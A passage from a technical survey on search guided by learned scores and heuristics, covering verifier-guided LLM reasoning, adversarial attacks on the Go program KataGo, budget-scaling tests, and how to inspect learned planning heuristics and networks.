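Guided search can also do worse than *repeated sampling*, in which a language model writes complete solutions independently. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, beam search guided by step scores led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. With 16 solutions, repeated sampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, where the search was guided by a score predicting whether the final answer would be correct, repeated sampling overtook it at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

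Guided search fell further behind on harder problems. With one model and the outcome-predicting score, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data excluded the hardest level, it trailed by 33 points on that level.

Guided search also used more computation per finished solution in this comparison, because it generated eight candidates at each step. But the measure favours repeated sampling, since it rewards variety and counts a success even if nobody can tell which solution is correct. Guided search also kept improving as it finished more solutions, though more slowly than repeated sampling. Its results sometimes got worse when it generated more candidates at each step without increasing the number it kept.

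Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of failed searches to selection, meaning that at some step the search generated at least one promising partial solution but kept none. They counted a partial solution as promising if any of 16 random completions (4 on GSM8K) reached the correct answer, so some of these had only a small chance of success.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of harm, from tests of a small maths model on five benchmarks. In the table, "vote" means returning the most common answer among 25 independent solutions. Beam search kept five partial solutions and tried five continuations of each. The last column shows the paper's proposed remedy, described below.

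| Correct answers (%) | One solution | Vote | Beam, step scores | Beam, outcome scores | Sampled guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 63.4 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 46.6 | 31.1 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 44.2 | 56.0 | 38.0 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| Compute per MATH problem (trillion operations) | 2.1 | 44.6 | 338.9 | 211.4 | 290.2 |

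Beam search with step scores did worse than a single unguided solution on three of the five benchmarks, despite using about 160 times as much compute. One reason is that a step can be correct without making progress. For example, restating the problem gets a high step score, so the search may keep solutions that get no closer to an answer. A score that predicts the final outcome avoids much of this problem.

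Fadeeva and colleagues then raised the number of partial solutions and the number of continuations together from 1 to 8. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, where the scorer had learned from the training problems. On unfamiliar data, the performance of beam search with step scores began to decline at about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on ScienceQA. Each curve uses only 100 questions, so its exact peak is uncertain.

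Scores can also be least reliable early in a solution, when a search makes its first choices. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found a correlation of about 0.5 between step scores and correctness near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions gave 72.7% correct answers over 23 sets of maths problems. Beam search (71.9%) and Monte Carlo tree search (71.2%) used more computation, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Always following the best of 20 possible next steps (71.2%) worked no better than following the best of 6 (71.6%).

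### Why value guidance helped at every budget in 2025

In a different design, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value function on 2.5 million solutions to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. Search guided by this function beat majority voting at every budget tested. With a budget of 256 solutions, it answered 45.7% of competition problems correctly, compared with 39.7% for majority voting and 43.2% for a vote weighted by the value function without guided search.

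Several differences may explain this success:

- The search selects rarely. It scores blocks of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), and the average solution has 11,219 tokens, so it makes about three selections per solution. Smaller blocks gave worse results.
- Each selection is mild. The search tries two continuations of each partial solution and keeps half of the candidates. If all candidates are equally good, those it keeps are overrated by 0.56 to 0.80 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.5 for the best of 10.
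- The value function had trained on solutions completed by the same language model. Older step scorers gave almost no gain from guided search on these long solutions.
- The program returns the winner of a weighted vote. When it returned the single best-scoring solution instead, guided search no longer had an advantage.

As a control, Wang, Zhou and colleagues selected blocks at random and kept the same final vote. Accuracy was lower, so the guidance itself contributed to the gain. Guided search had a smaller advantage when the same value function guided a larger model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, guided search averaged 61.0% and ordinary voting 59.6%, but on one of the four competitions ordinary voting scored 67.0% and guided search 59.6%.

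An average can also hide a decline on one kind of problem. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a search that goes back to a chosen point in a solution and rewrites the rest, up to 15 times. When a learned value function chose the point, accuracy over 902 problems rose with each increase in the search budget, by 2.5 percentage points in total. A second measure, which combines the final result with the value function's estimates, peaked early on two of the six benchmarks. The early peaks could mean that more search made answers worse, but they don't prove it, because this measure is not accuracy. One of the two benchmarks had only 30 problems, so it barely affected the average.

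Lu and colleagues prove that a larger budget never worsens the expected result of their search if the value function is exact and actions have predictable results. The proof does not cover learned values. On small artificial trees with exact values, the larger budget gave a better result in all 1,920 comparisons between neighbouring budgets.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, is a very strong player with serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes *adversaries*, programs trained to beat KataGo. The first won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, using a trick that involved passing. After KataGo was patched against this trick, a second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched version, which also played without search. The second adversary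 exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge the safety of stones that form a ring.

More search reduced the adversary's success but did not eliminate it. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 *visits* (passes of the search through the tree) per move, and 72% against the unpatched version at ten million. Because the versions differ, the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of search alone. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Searching further helps little as long as the positions in the tree contain the same misjudged group, because the network repeats its error in each of them. The search can correct the evaluation only when it reaches the capture.

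KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself began from handwritten examples of the attack, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the new networks defended well against the original adversary, but further training produced an adversary that won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. New adversaries then beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024, and a human expert could replicate the attacks. By mid-2024, the defences had therefore stopped particular attacks but had not removed the weakness. These tests do not cover later networks.

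Average playing strength barely reflects such states because ordinary games rarely reach them. If a fatal position occurs in one of every 100,000 games, a test of 10,000 games has about a 90% chance of missing it. An opponent that knows how to create the position can make it occur in almost every game. A search can have a similar effect without an opponent, because it looks for states with high scores and may reach overrated ones that random testing would miss.

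### The budget test

To find out whether more search helps, a builder can double the budget repeatedly and measure how many tasks the system really solves. The test has five steps:

1. Choose new tasks whose results a program can check without the learned score. Include larger and less familiar tasks.
2. Run the same tasks with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Change one setting at a time, such as beam width or the number of continuations.
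3. Give an unguided method the same total compute, including the compute that the scorer uses. Repeated sampling with a vote is suitable for language models, and a search without the learned heuristic is suitable for planning. Random selection within the same search is a useful extra control.
4. Save a sample of the states the search selected and a random sample of all the states it generated. Compare their scores with their true values.
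5. Report the results for each type and size of task as well as the average.

For small planning tasks, an optimal planner can supply the true values for step 4. In language-model reasoning, the builder can complete each partial solution many times and use the share of correct answers, provided that the score is meant to predict this share. The amount by which the score exceeds the truth is the overestimation. (For a heuristic, it is the amount by which the estimate falls below the true distance.)

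| Result as the budget grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Overestimation grows on selected states but not on random ones, and success falls | The search is selecting the scorer's errors |
| Overestimation is large on both | The scorer is generally too optimistic on these tasks |
| Success rises, but more slowly than with repeated sampling | The search discards too much variety |
| Overestimation grows on selected states, but success still rises | The score is imperfect but still useful |

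Running the same tasks at both budgets makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that doubling the budget on 400 tasks gains 15 successes and loses 30. Success falls by 3.75 percentage points, which would be about one standard error if the two results came from separate sets of tasks. With the same tasks, 45 outcomes changed, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, would occur in about 4% of tests if doubling the budget made no difference. After picking the best budget, the builder should measure it again on new tasks, because its first result is likely to be too high.

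Two simpler checks that Dalal and colleagues suggest can be run first: comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set, and looking at the difference between the two best scores. In one of their tests, 44% of 2,770 selections had a difference below 0.1, and one correct solution lost by 0.009. However, a small difference can also mean that the two candidates are equally good, and a network can score a wrong candidate well above the others.

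For planning, Hadar and colleagues plot the heuristic value of each expanded state against the number of expansions. If the values stay low for a long stretch and the search doesn't reach a goal, this suggests that it is stuck among states that the heuristic rates as closer to a goal than they are.

### Remedies and their limits

Averaging the scores of several networks removes some of their random error. If each network has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of m networks has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With ρ = 0.5, averaging four networks reduces the overrating of the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options from 2.5 to 2.0. Adding more networks can't reduce it below 1.8, because averaging does little to reduce errors that all the networks share.

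In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined averaging with a training method that produces less variable scores. The combination raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points across four search algorithms and three benchmarks. They also merged partial solutions with the same meaning, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". On GSM8K, merging alone cut the text generated by best-first search by almost two thirds and slightly raised its accuracy.

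Comparing states that are further apart reduces the effect of random errors. Czechowski and colleagues do this with subgoals about four steps ahead. In an artificial grid with large errors, their search solved 98.3% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for ordinary best-first search, but the experiment always supplied one ideal subgoal. In Sokoban, 17% of the subgoals their network generated were further from the solution and 5% were dead ends. The method still raised success on 12 × 12 boards from 83% to 93% with the largest budget. A search that uses only subgoals may miss a plan that exists.

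Including unguided samples gives some protection against a bad score. If half of the finished solutions are unguided, the system is at least as likely to produce a correct one as repeated sampling with half the budget, though it still needs a way to recognise it. When the score is good, the unguided samples lower performance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that choosing at random in about half of their parallel searches gave results between those of fully guided and fully random search.

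A score can also influence which step is chosen without fully determining it. Fadeeva and colleagues' program multiplies the step score by a prediction of the final outcome, raises the product to a power α, and accepts a proposed step with that probability. At α = 10, a product of 0.9 gives a 35% chance of acceptance, while 0.5 gives 0.1%. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

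This method had the best average accuracy in the tests, 63.1%, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary vote over 25 solutions, but it used about 6.5 times as much compute. The proof that it samples from the intended distribution assumes exact scores and holds exactly only when the program accepts one of the proposals. At α = 1, the program rejected all five proposals in about 46% of steps.

Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the expected overrating from the best score, but have not tested this. The correction can change the choice only if it differs between candidates in the same pool, for example by penalising states where the network is less certain. For a heuristic, this means raising uncertain estimates, whereas Marom and Rosman lower them to avoid overestimating distances. Protecting against overrated states can therefore conflict with keeping a heuristic admissible.

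Training on the states that a search exploits addresses the errors directly, but the next search may find different errors, as the later attacks on KataGo did. After each round of training, the builder should repeat the budget test with the new network and look for new failures as well as retesting the old ones.

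## Reading what a heuristic has learned

Tests can show that a heuristic makes errors without showing why. Reading the heuristic sometimes reveals the cause, or a fault that no test task triggers. How much a reviewer can learn this way depends on the heuristic's form. One person can read all of a short program, but only part of a weighted sum of ten thousand counts. To interpret a trained network, reviewers have to run experiments on it.

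### A Spanner heuristic, line by line

Corrêa and colleagues print two of the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote for them. The one for Spanner, where a worker collects spanners on a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, is 135 lines of Python. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, compute the number of steps from every location to every other one that the worker can reach from it.
2. In each state, list the loose nuts and the usable spanners.
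3. Take the nuts one at a time and give each the unused spanner with the lowest cost. For a carried spanner, the cost is the number of steps to the nut plus 1 for tightening it. For a spanner on the ground, it is the steps to the spanner, 1 for picking it up, the steps from there to the nut, and 1 for tightening.
4. If no reachable spanner is left for a nut, add 1,000,000.
5. Return the total.

To test this rule by hand, suppose the path runs from A to B to C to the gate. There is one spanner at B and one at C, and the gate has two loose nuts.

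| State | Estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at A with no spanner | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 |
| Worker at B with no spanner | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 |
| Worker at B, carrying the spanner from B | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Worker at C with no spanner | 3 + 1,000,000 | infinite |

In the last row, the worker has walked past the spanner at B and cannot go back for it. The program detects the dead end because step 1 found no route from C to B. Its estimate is huge but finite, so the heuristic is safe here.

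The other estimates are too high because the program counts the walk to the gate once for every nut. With n loose nuts, d steps to the gate and c carried spanners (at most n), it returns n·d + 2n − c, while the shortest plan has d + 2n − c actions. A* could return a suboptimal plan with such estimates, but greedy search goes straight to the goal by an optimal plan, because some useful action lowers the estimate in every solvable state. A step forward lowers it by n, unless the step leaves behind a spanner that the worker needs. Tightening a nut lowers it by 1, and so does picking up a spanner when the worker carries fewer than n.

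This argument covers one-way paths of any length with all the nuts at the gate, which no finite set of test tasks could do. It also suggests that 20 of the 90 test tasks went unsolved because the Python planner was too slow, not because the heuristic guided it poorly.

Reading the code also reveals three faults that the competition tasks are unlikely to expose:

- The program looks for a worker named "bob". If the worker has any other name, it returns infinity in every state, and a search that discards such states reports that no plan exists.
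- It recognises nuts and spanners by their names. It would skip a nut called "bolt1", as if tightening it cost nothing.
- It stores the goal but never uses it. If the goal requires only one of two nuts to be tight, the estimate still includes both.

Corrêa and colleagues included two example tasks in each request because, with only one, language models sometimes inferred wrong patterns about object names. The second example did not prevent that here. Renaming every object in a task and checking that the estimate stays the same catches the first two faults.

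### Comments that do not match the code

The name "bob" appears in the program's comments, but comments can also be wrong. According to a comment in the Blocksworld program, blocks not mentioned in the goal do not affect the heuristic. However, for each misplaced goal block, the code adds 2 · (blocks above it + 1), and this count includes blocks not mentioned in the goal.

Suppose the goal is to have A on B, and a block X that the goal doesn't mention is on top of A. The program returns 4, compared with 2 if X is on the table. The higher value is correct, because the plan has to move X out of the way first, which takes two actions. The comment is wrong, and a reviewer who read only the comment would report a weakness that the heuristic does not have.

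The published description of this heuristic is also slightly wrong. Corrêa and colleagues write that it adds 2 for each block above a misplaced block, plus 1. That would give 1 for a misplaced block with nothing on top, but the code returns 2. The code adds 1 only for a block the robot arm is holding.

The evolved pattern generators of Phung and colleagues have similar problems with names. In the program for Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches and serving them to children, the function `count_vars` counts objects instead of variables. Its limit of 20 therefore does not limit the number of facts in a pattern, and some patterns contain up to 64. The variable `tray_to_loc` appears to hold the location of each tray, but the program goes through every place where a tray could be and keeps only the last one. Neither mistake can make the heuristic overestimate, and a separate check rejects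 patterns that are too large.

We can still learn something about the domains from these programs. The Childsnack program groups all the facts about one sandwich: whether it exists yet, whether it is in the kitchen or on a tray, and whether it is gluten-free. Its largest patterns combine one child's goal with the trays and sandwiches that could serve that child. On every task it solved, the search with the program's patterns needed roughly a tenth as many expansions as with systematically chosen small patterns. This suggests that small patterns miss the interactions among sandwiches, trays and allergies.

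A sensible explanation does not guarantee good results. The program for Miconic tracks each passenger's whole journey together with the relevant lift positions, which sounds just as reasonable, but it solved far fewer tasks than small patterns did.

### What the weight of a WL feature means

In a linear model on WL features, each weight is how much the estimate changes when the count of one local pattern rises by 1 and the other counts stay the same. But a single action usually changes several counts because the patterns overlap.

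In Chen and colleagues' Blocksworld model, one feature counts the blocks that are correctly on the table and have the correct block on top. Three other features had the same value as this one in every training state, and all four received the same weight. Their weights add up to −1.76, the largest total for any such group. The four features therefore lower the estimate by 1.76 for each of these blocks, which makes sense because the block does not have to move again.

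Features that always agree in training can still measure different things. For example, one feature might count the blocks that are correctly on the table, and another only those that also have the correct block on top. If the two counts are equal in every training state, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Suppose this sum is −1.76 and the counts in a new state are 5 and 2.

| How training divides the weight | Contribution to the estimate |
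|---|---|
| All on the first feature | −8.8 |
| Half on each | −6.2 |
| All on the second feature | −3.5 |

All three models fit the training data equally well, but their estimates for the new state differ by up to 5.3 steps. A reviewer interpreting the feature with the largest weight should therefore check which other features had the same values as that feature in training.

The number of features in a model varies greatly between domains: 108 for Miconic, 350 for Spanner, 10,444 for Blocksworld and 23,202 for Rovers. At one minute per feature, the Spanner model takes about six hours to read and the Rovers model about 48 eight-hour days. A reader can manage a few hundred features but not ten thousand, though there is no sharp limit. A short list can still be incomplete. The Sokoban model has only 110 features, and Chen and colleagues note that WL features with few rounds cannot express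 routes across a map.

A model can be made smaller without making it worse. In the study of a million planning runs, Chen tested a pruning method that removes features with the same training values as others, provided that no remaining feature depends on them. It also removes features that appear less than 1% of the time. The best pruned model solved 447 tasks, and the best unpruned one solved 444. The best model trained with Lasso, a method that pushes many weights to zero, solved only 351. However, pruning keeps only one of several meanings that the training data cannot distinguish, and it drops rare patterns that may matter in unusual states.

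### Logical features

*Logical features* describe sets of objects or pairs of objects in a formal language. For example, a feature can be the set of pairs (x, y) for which the goal requires x to be on y but x isn't there yet. The number of pairs is the number of unmet "on" goals. Each feature translates into a short sentence, although long expressions are harder to follow.

The search rules in Drexler and colleagues' October 2026 work use such features. Some of these rules mark points where the search may have to backtrack, but none estimates a distance. In Peg Solitaire, each jump removes the peg jumped over. The policy for this game has five rules, and its main feature, r, is the number of pegs minus two.

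1. If r is above zero, choose a peg that can jump.
2. Choose a position where it can land.
3. Make the jump, which lowers r.
4. End the move and return to rule 1.
5. If r is zero, make the last jump onto the position that the goal requires.

A reader can easily see from the rules that a run must end, because the third rule lowers r and no rule in the loop raises it. The rules also show that the policy has not learned which peg is a good choice, so the search has to try the candidates, with two choices for every jump. The policy solved 27 of 30 test tasks, and all 30 when the search also recorded the choice points it had already explored.

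In nine of the ten competition domains, the policies have 3 to 19 features and 3 to 28 rules. A policy for another set of Sokoban tasks has 64 features and 182 rules, which makes it hard to read, and it solved only 3 of 30 tasks. A policy's length also depends on which features the language allows. Drexler and colleagues allow features that combine relations among several objects, such as a worker, a box and two neighbouring squares. Without these features, the policy for Rovers grew from 28 rules to 91 and needed 15 backtracking rules instead of none, although both versions solved all 90 test tasks.

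The proofs establish termination for every task in a domain, but success only for individual training tasks, and some of those checks ran out of time or memory. For Childsnack, the proofs of success cover 240 of the 360 training tasks. The policy solved all 90 test tasks, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it succeeds throughout the domain.

### Probing and intervention

The weights of a trained network rarely have such direct meanings, so researchers instead study its *activations*, the numbers its units produce for a given input. In *probing*, they train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a concept such as the direction a box will move next from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept.

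A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. A Sokoban network receives a picture of the board, so a probe can probably work out the number of boxes from the network's early activations, even if the choice of move doesn't depend on this number. An *intervention* tests for a causal effect. Researchers change the activations that are supposed to represent a concept, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its decision changes as predicted.

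Large interventions can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good experiment therefore includes a control that changes the same number of other units by a similar amount.

### A Sokoban network that builds plans

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from a Sokoban network that learned by trial and error. For every move, it runs through its three layers three times. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each a grid of numbers the size of the board.

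Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network often pauses for a few steps before it acts, and that its internal plan changes faster during these pauses. The network also solves more levels when given extra time to process the first position, a gain of 4.7%. Bush and colleagues (2025) then used probes to locate the plan, and their images suggested that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

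Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan from single channels, without probes. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels hold near-term moves and others hold later ones, so the plan can include two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

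The network's weights show how it builds these plans:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes, targets and the player as the start or end of a path.
2. It extends each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so it tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps. Another path can then take over.
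4. If two paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information certain channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current position. This avoids some of the unnatural activations that setting the channels to zero throughout would cause.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
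|---|---|
| All 59 channels that hold paths | 57.6% |
| 37 of these, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, because 37 channels were erased in both. Another experiment tested, on 10,000 moves, whether changing the channels according to their labels would make the network take a different action. This worked 98.9% to 99.7% of the time for the channels that hold the next action and 86.3% of the time for those that hold box paths. It worked only 53.2% of the time for the channels that hold the player's own path, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

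Interventions based on the earlier probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes but only 20.7% for the player. A probe can therefore identify a direction in the activations that influences the network's decisions much less than the channels do.

The researchers also used their account to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. This is a single example, but they could not have predicted the result from a purely descriptive account.

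The account is partial. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels that hold no paths also made the network solve fewer levels. The main labels describe paths, objects and next moves, but they do not explain how the network calculates its value estimate, which a search would use as a heuristic. The main findings held for four other networks with the same design, so they are not specific to one training run, but they may not apply to other designs.

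### Chess networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network can choose good moves without a search. They selected puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, and replaced the Leela network's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the activations on certain squares involved in later moves of the solution had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line as best.

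The selection favours positions where looking ahead is useful, so these results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines. The effects varied greatly between positions.

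Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn from a network's concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that were rare in human games but that another program could learn. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions, on which all four improved. The concepts must therefore carry useful information about chess, but a study of four players cannot measure the gain precisely, and this one was not designed to find the network's errors.

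### What reading can and cannot rule out

Reading a heuristic can reveal faults that tests miss, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If every competition task names the worker "bob", running 90 of them won't expose a heuristic's dependence on that name, but a reader can find it in a minute. Reading also suggests new tests, such as renaming the objects or adding a nut that the goal does not mention.

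The main objection is that explaining a network's typical behaviour does not limit what it does in rare states. If an explanation is correct in 99.9% of states, a search that evaluates 100,000 states will meet about 100 where the explanation is wrong, and it will favour any of these that the network overrates. For example, a good explanation of how KataGo plays ordinary positions would not have ruled out its weakness against ring-shaped groups. Averages over many moves, such as the success rates of the Sokoban interventions, have the same limitation.

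The objection is weaker for short programs. A reader can follow every branch of the Spanner heuristic, so the argument that greedy search goes straight to the goal covers rare states as well as common ones. The argument depends on stated conditions, such as a one-way path and a worker with the right name, and on the reader making no mistake. The planner can check the conditions before it searches, and a proof checker can check the reasoning, as in the work of Pereira and colleagues. Nobody has an account of a network that is complete enough to support such an argument.

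A network also takes much more work to inspect than a short program. One person can check a 135-line program in an afternoon. In the Sokoban study, researchers inspected 96 channels by hand and ran several kinds of intervention, but still left part of the network unexplained. For most builders, this effort makes sense only if they will use the network for a long time or if its failures would have serious consequences. Otherwise, their time is usually better spent on harder tests or on replacing the network with a heuristic that people can read.

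### What a reviewer should ask for

| Form | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Program written by a language model | Hand-worked estimates for a few small states, including a dead end; the same estimates after renaming every object; a list of the assumptions in the code and a check for each; a description that someone wrote from the code with the comments removed |
| Evolved pattern generator | The actual patterns for one small task, with their sizes; a comparison with random patterns of the same sizes |
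| Linear model on WL features | The features that contribute most (weight times count) in states where the search went wrong; any others that had identical values in training; the share of patterns in larger tasks that training never included |
| Rules with logical features | A one-sentence meaning for each feature; the exact statement that each proof covers; the number of training tasks with a completed proof; the choices left to the search |
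| Trained network | Interventions as well as probes; controls of equal size; the rule for selecting positions; results for networks from other training runs; the share of units without an explanation; the same experiments on states where the network is known to fail |
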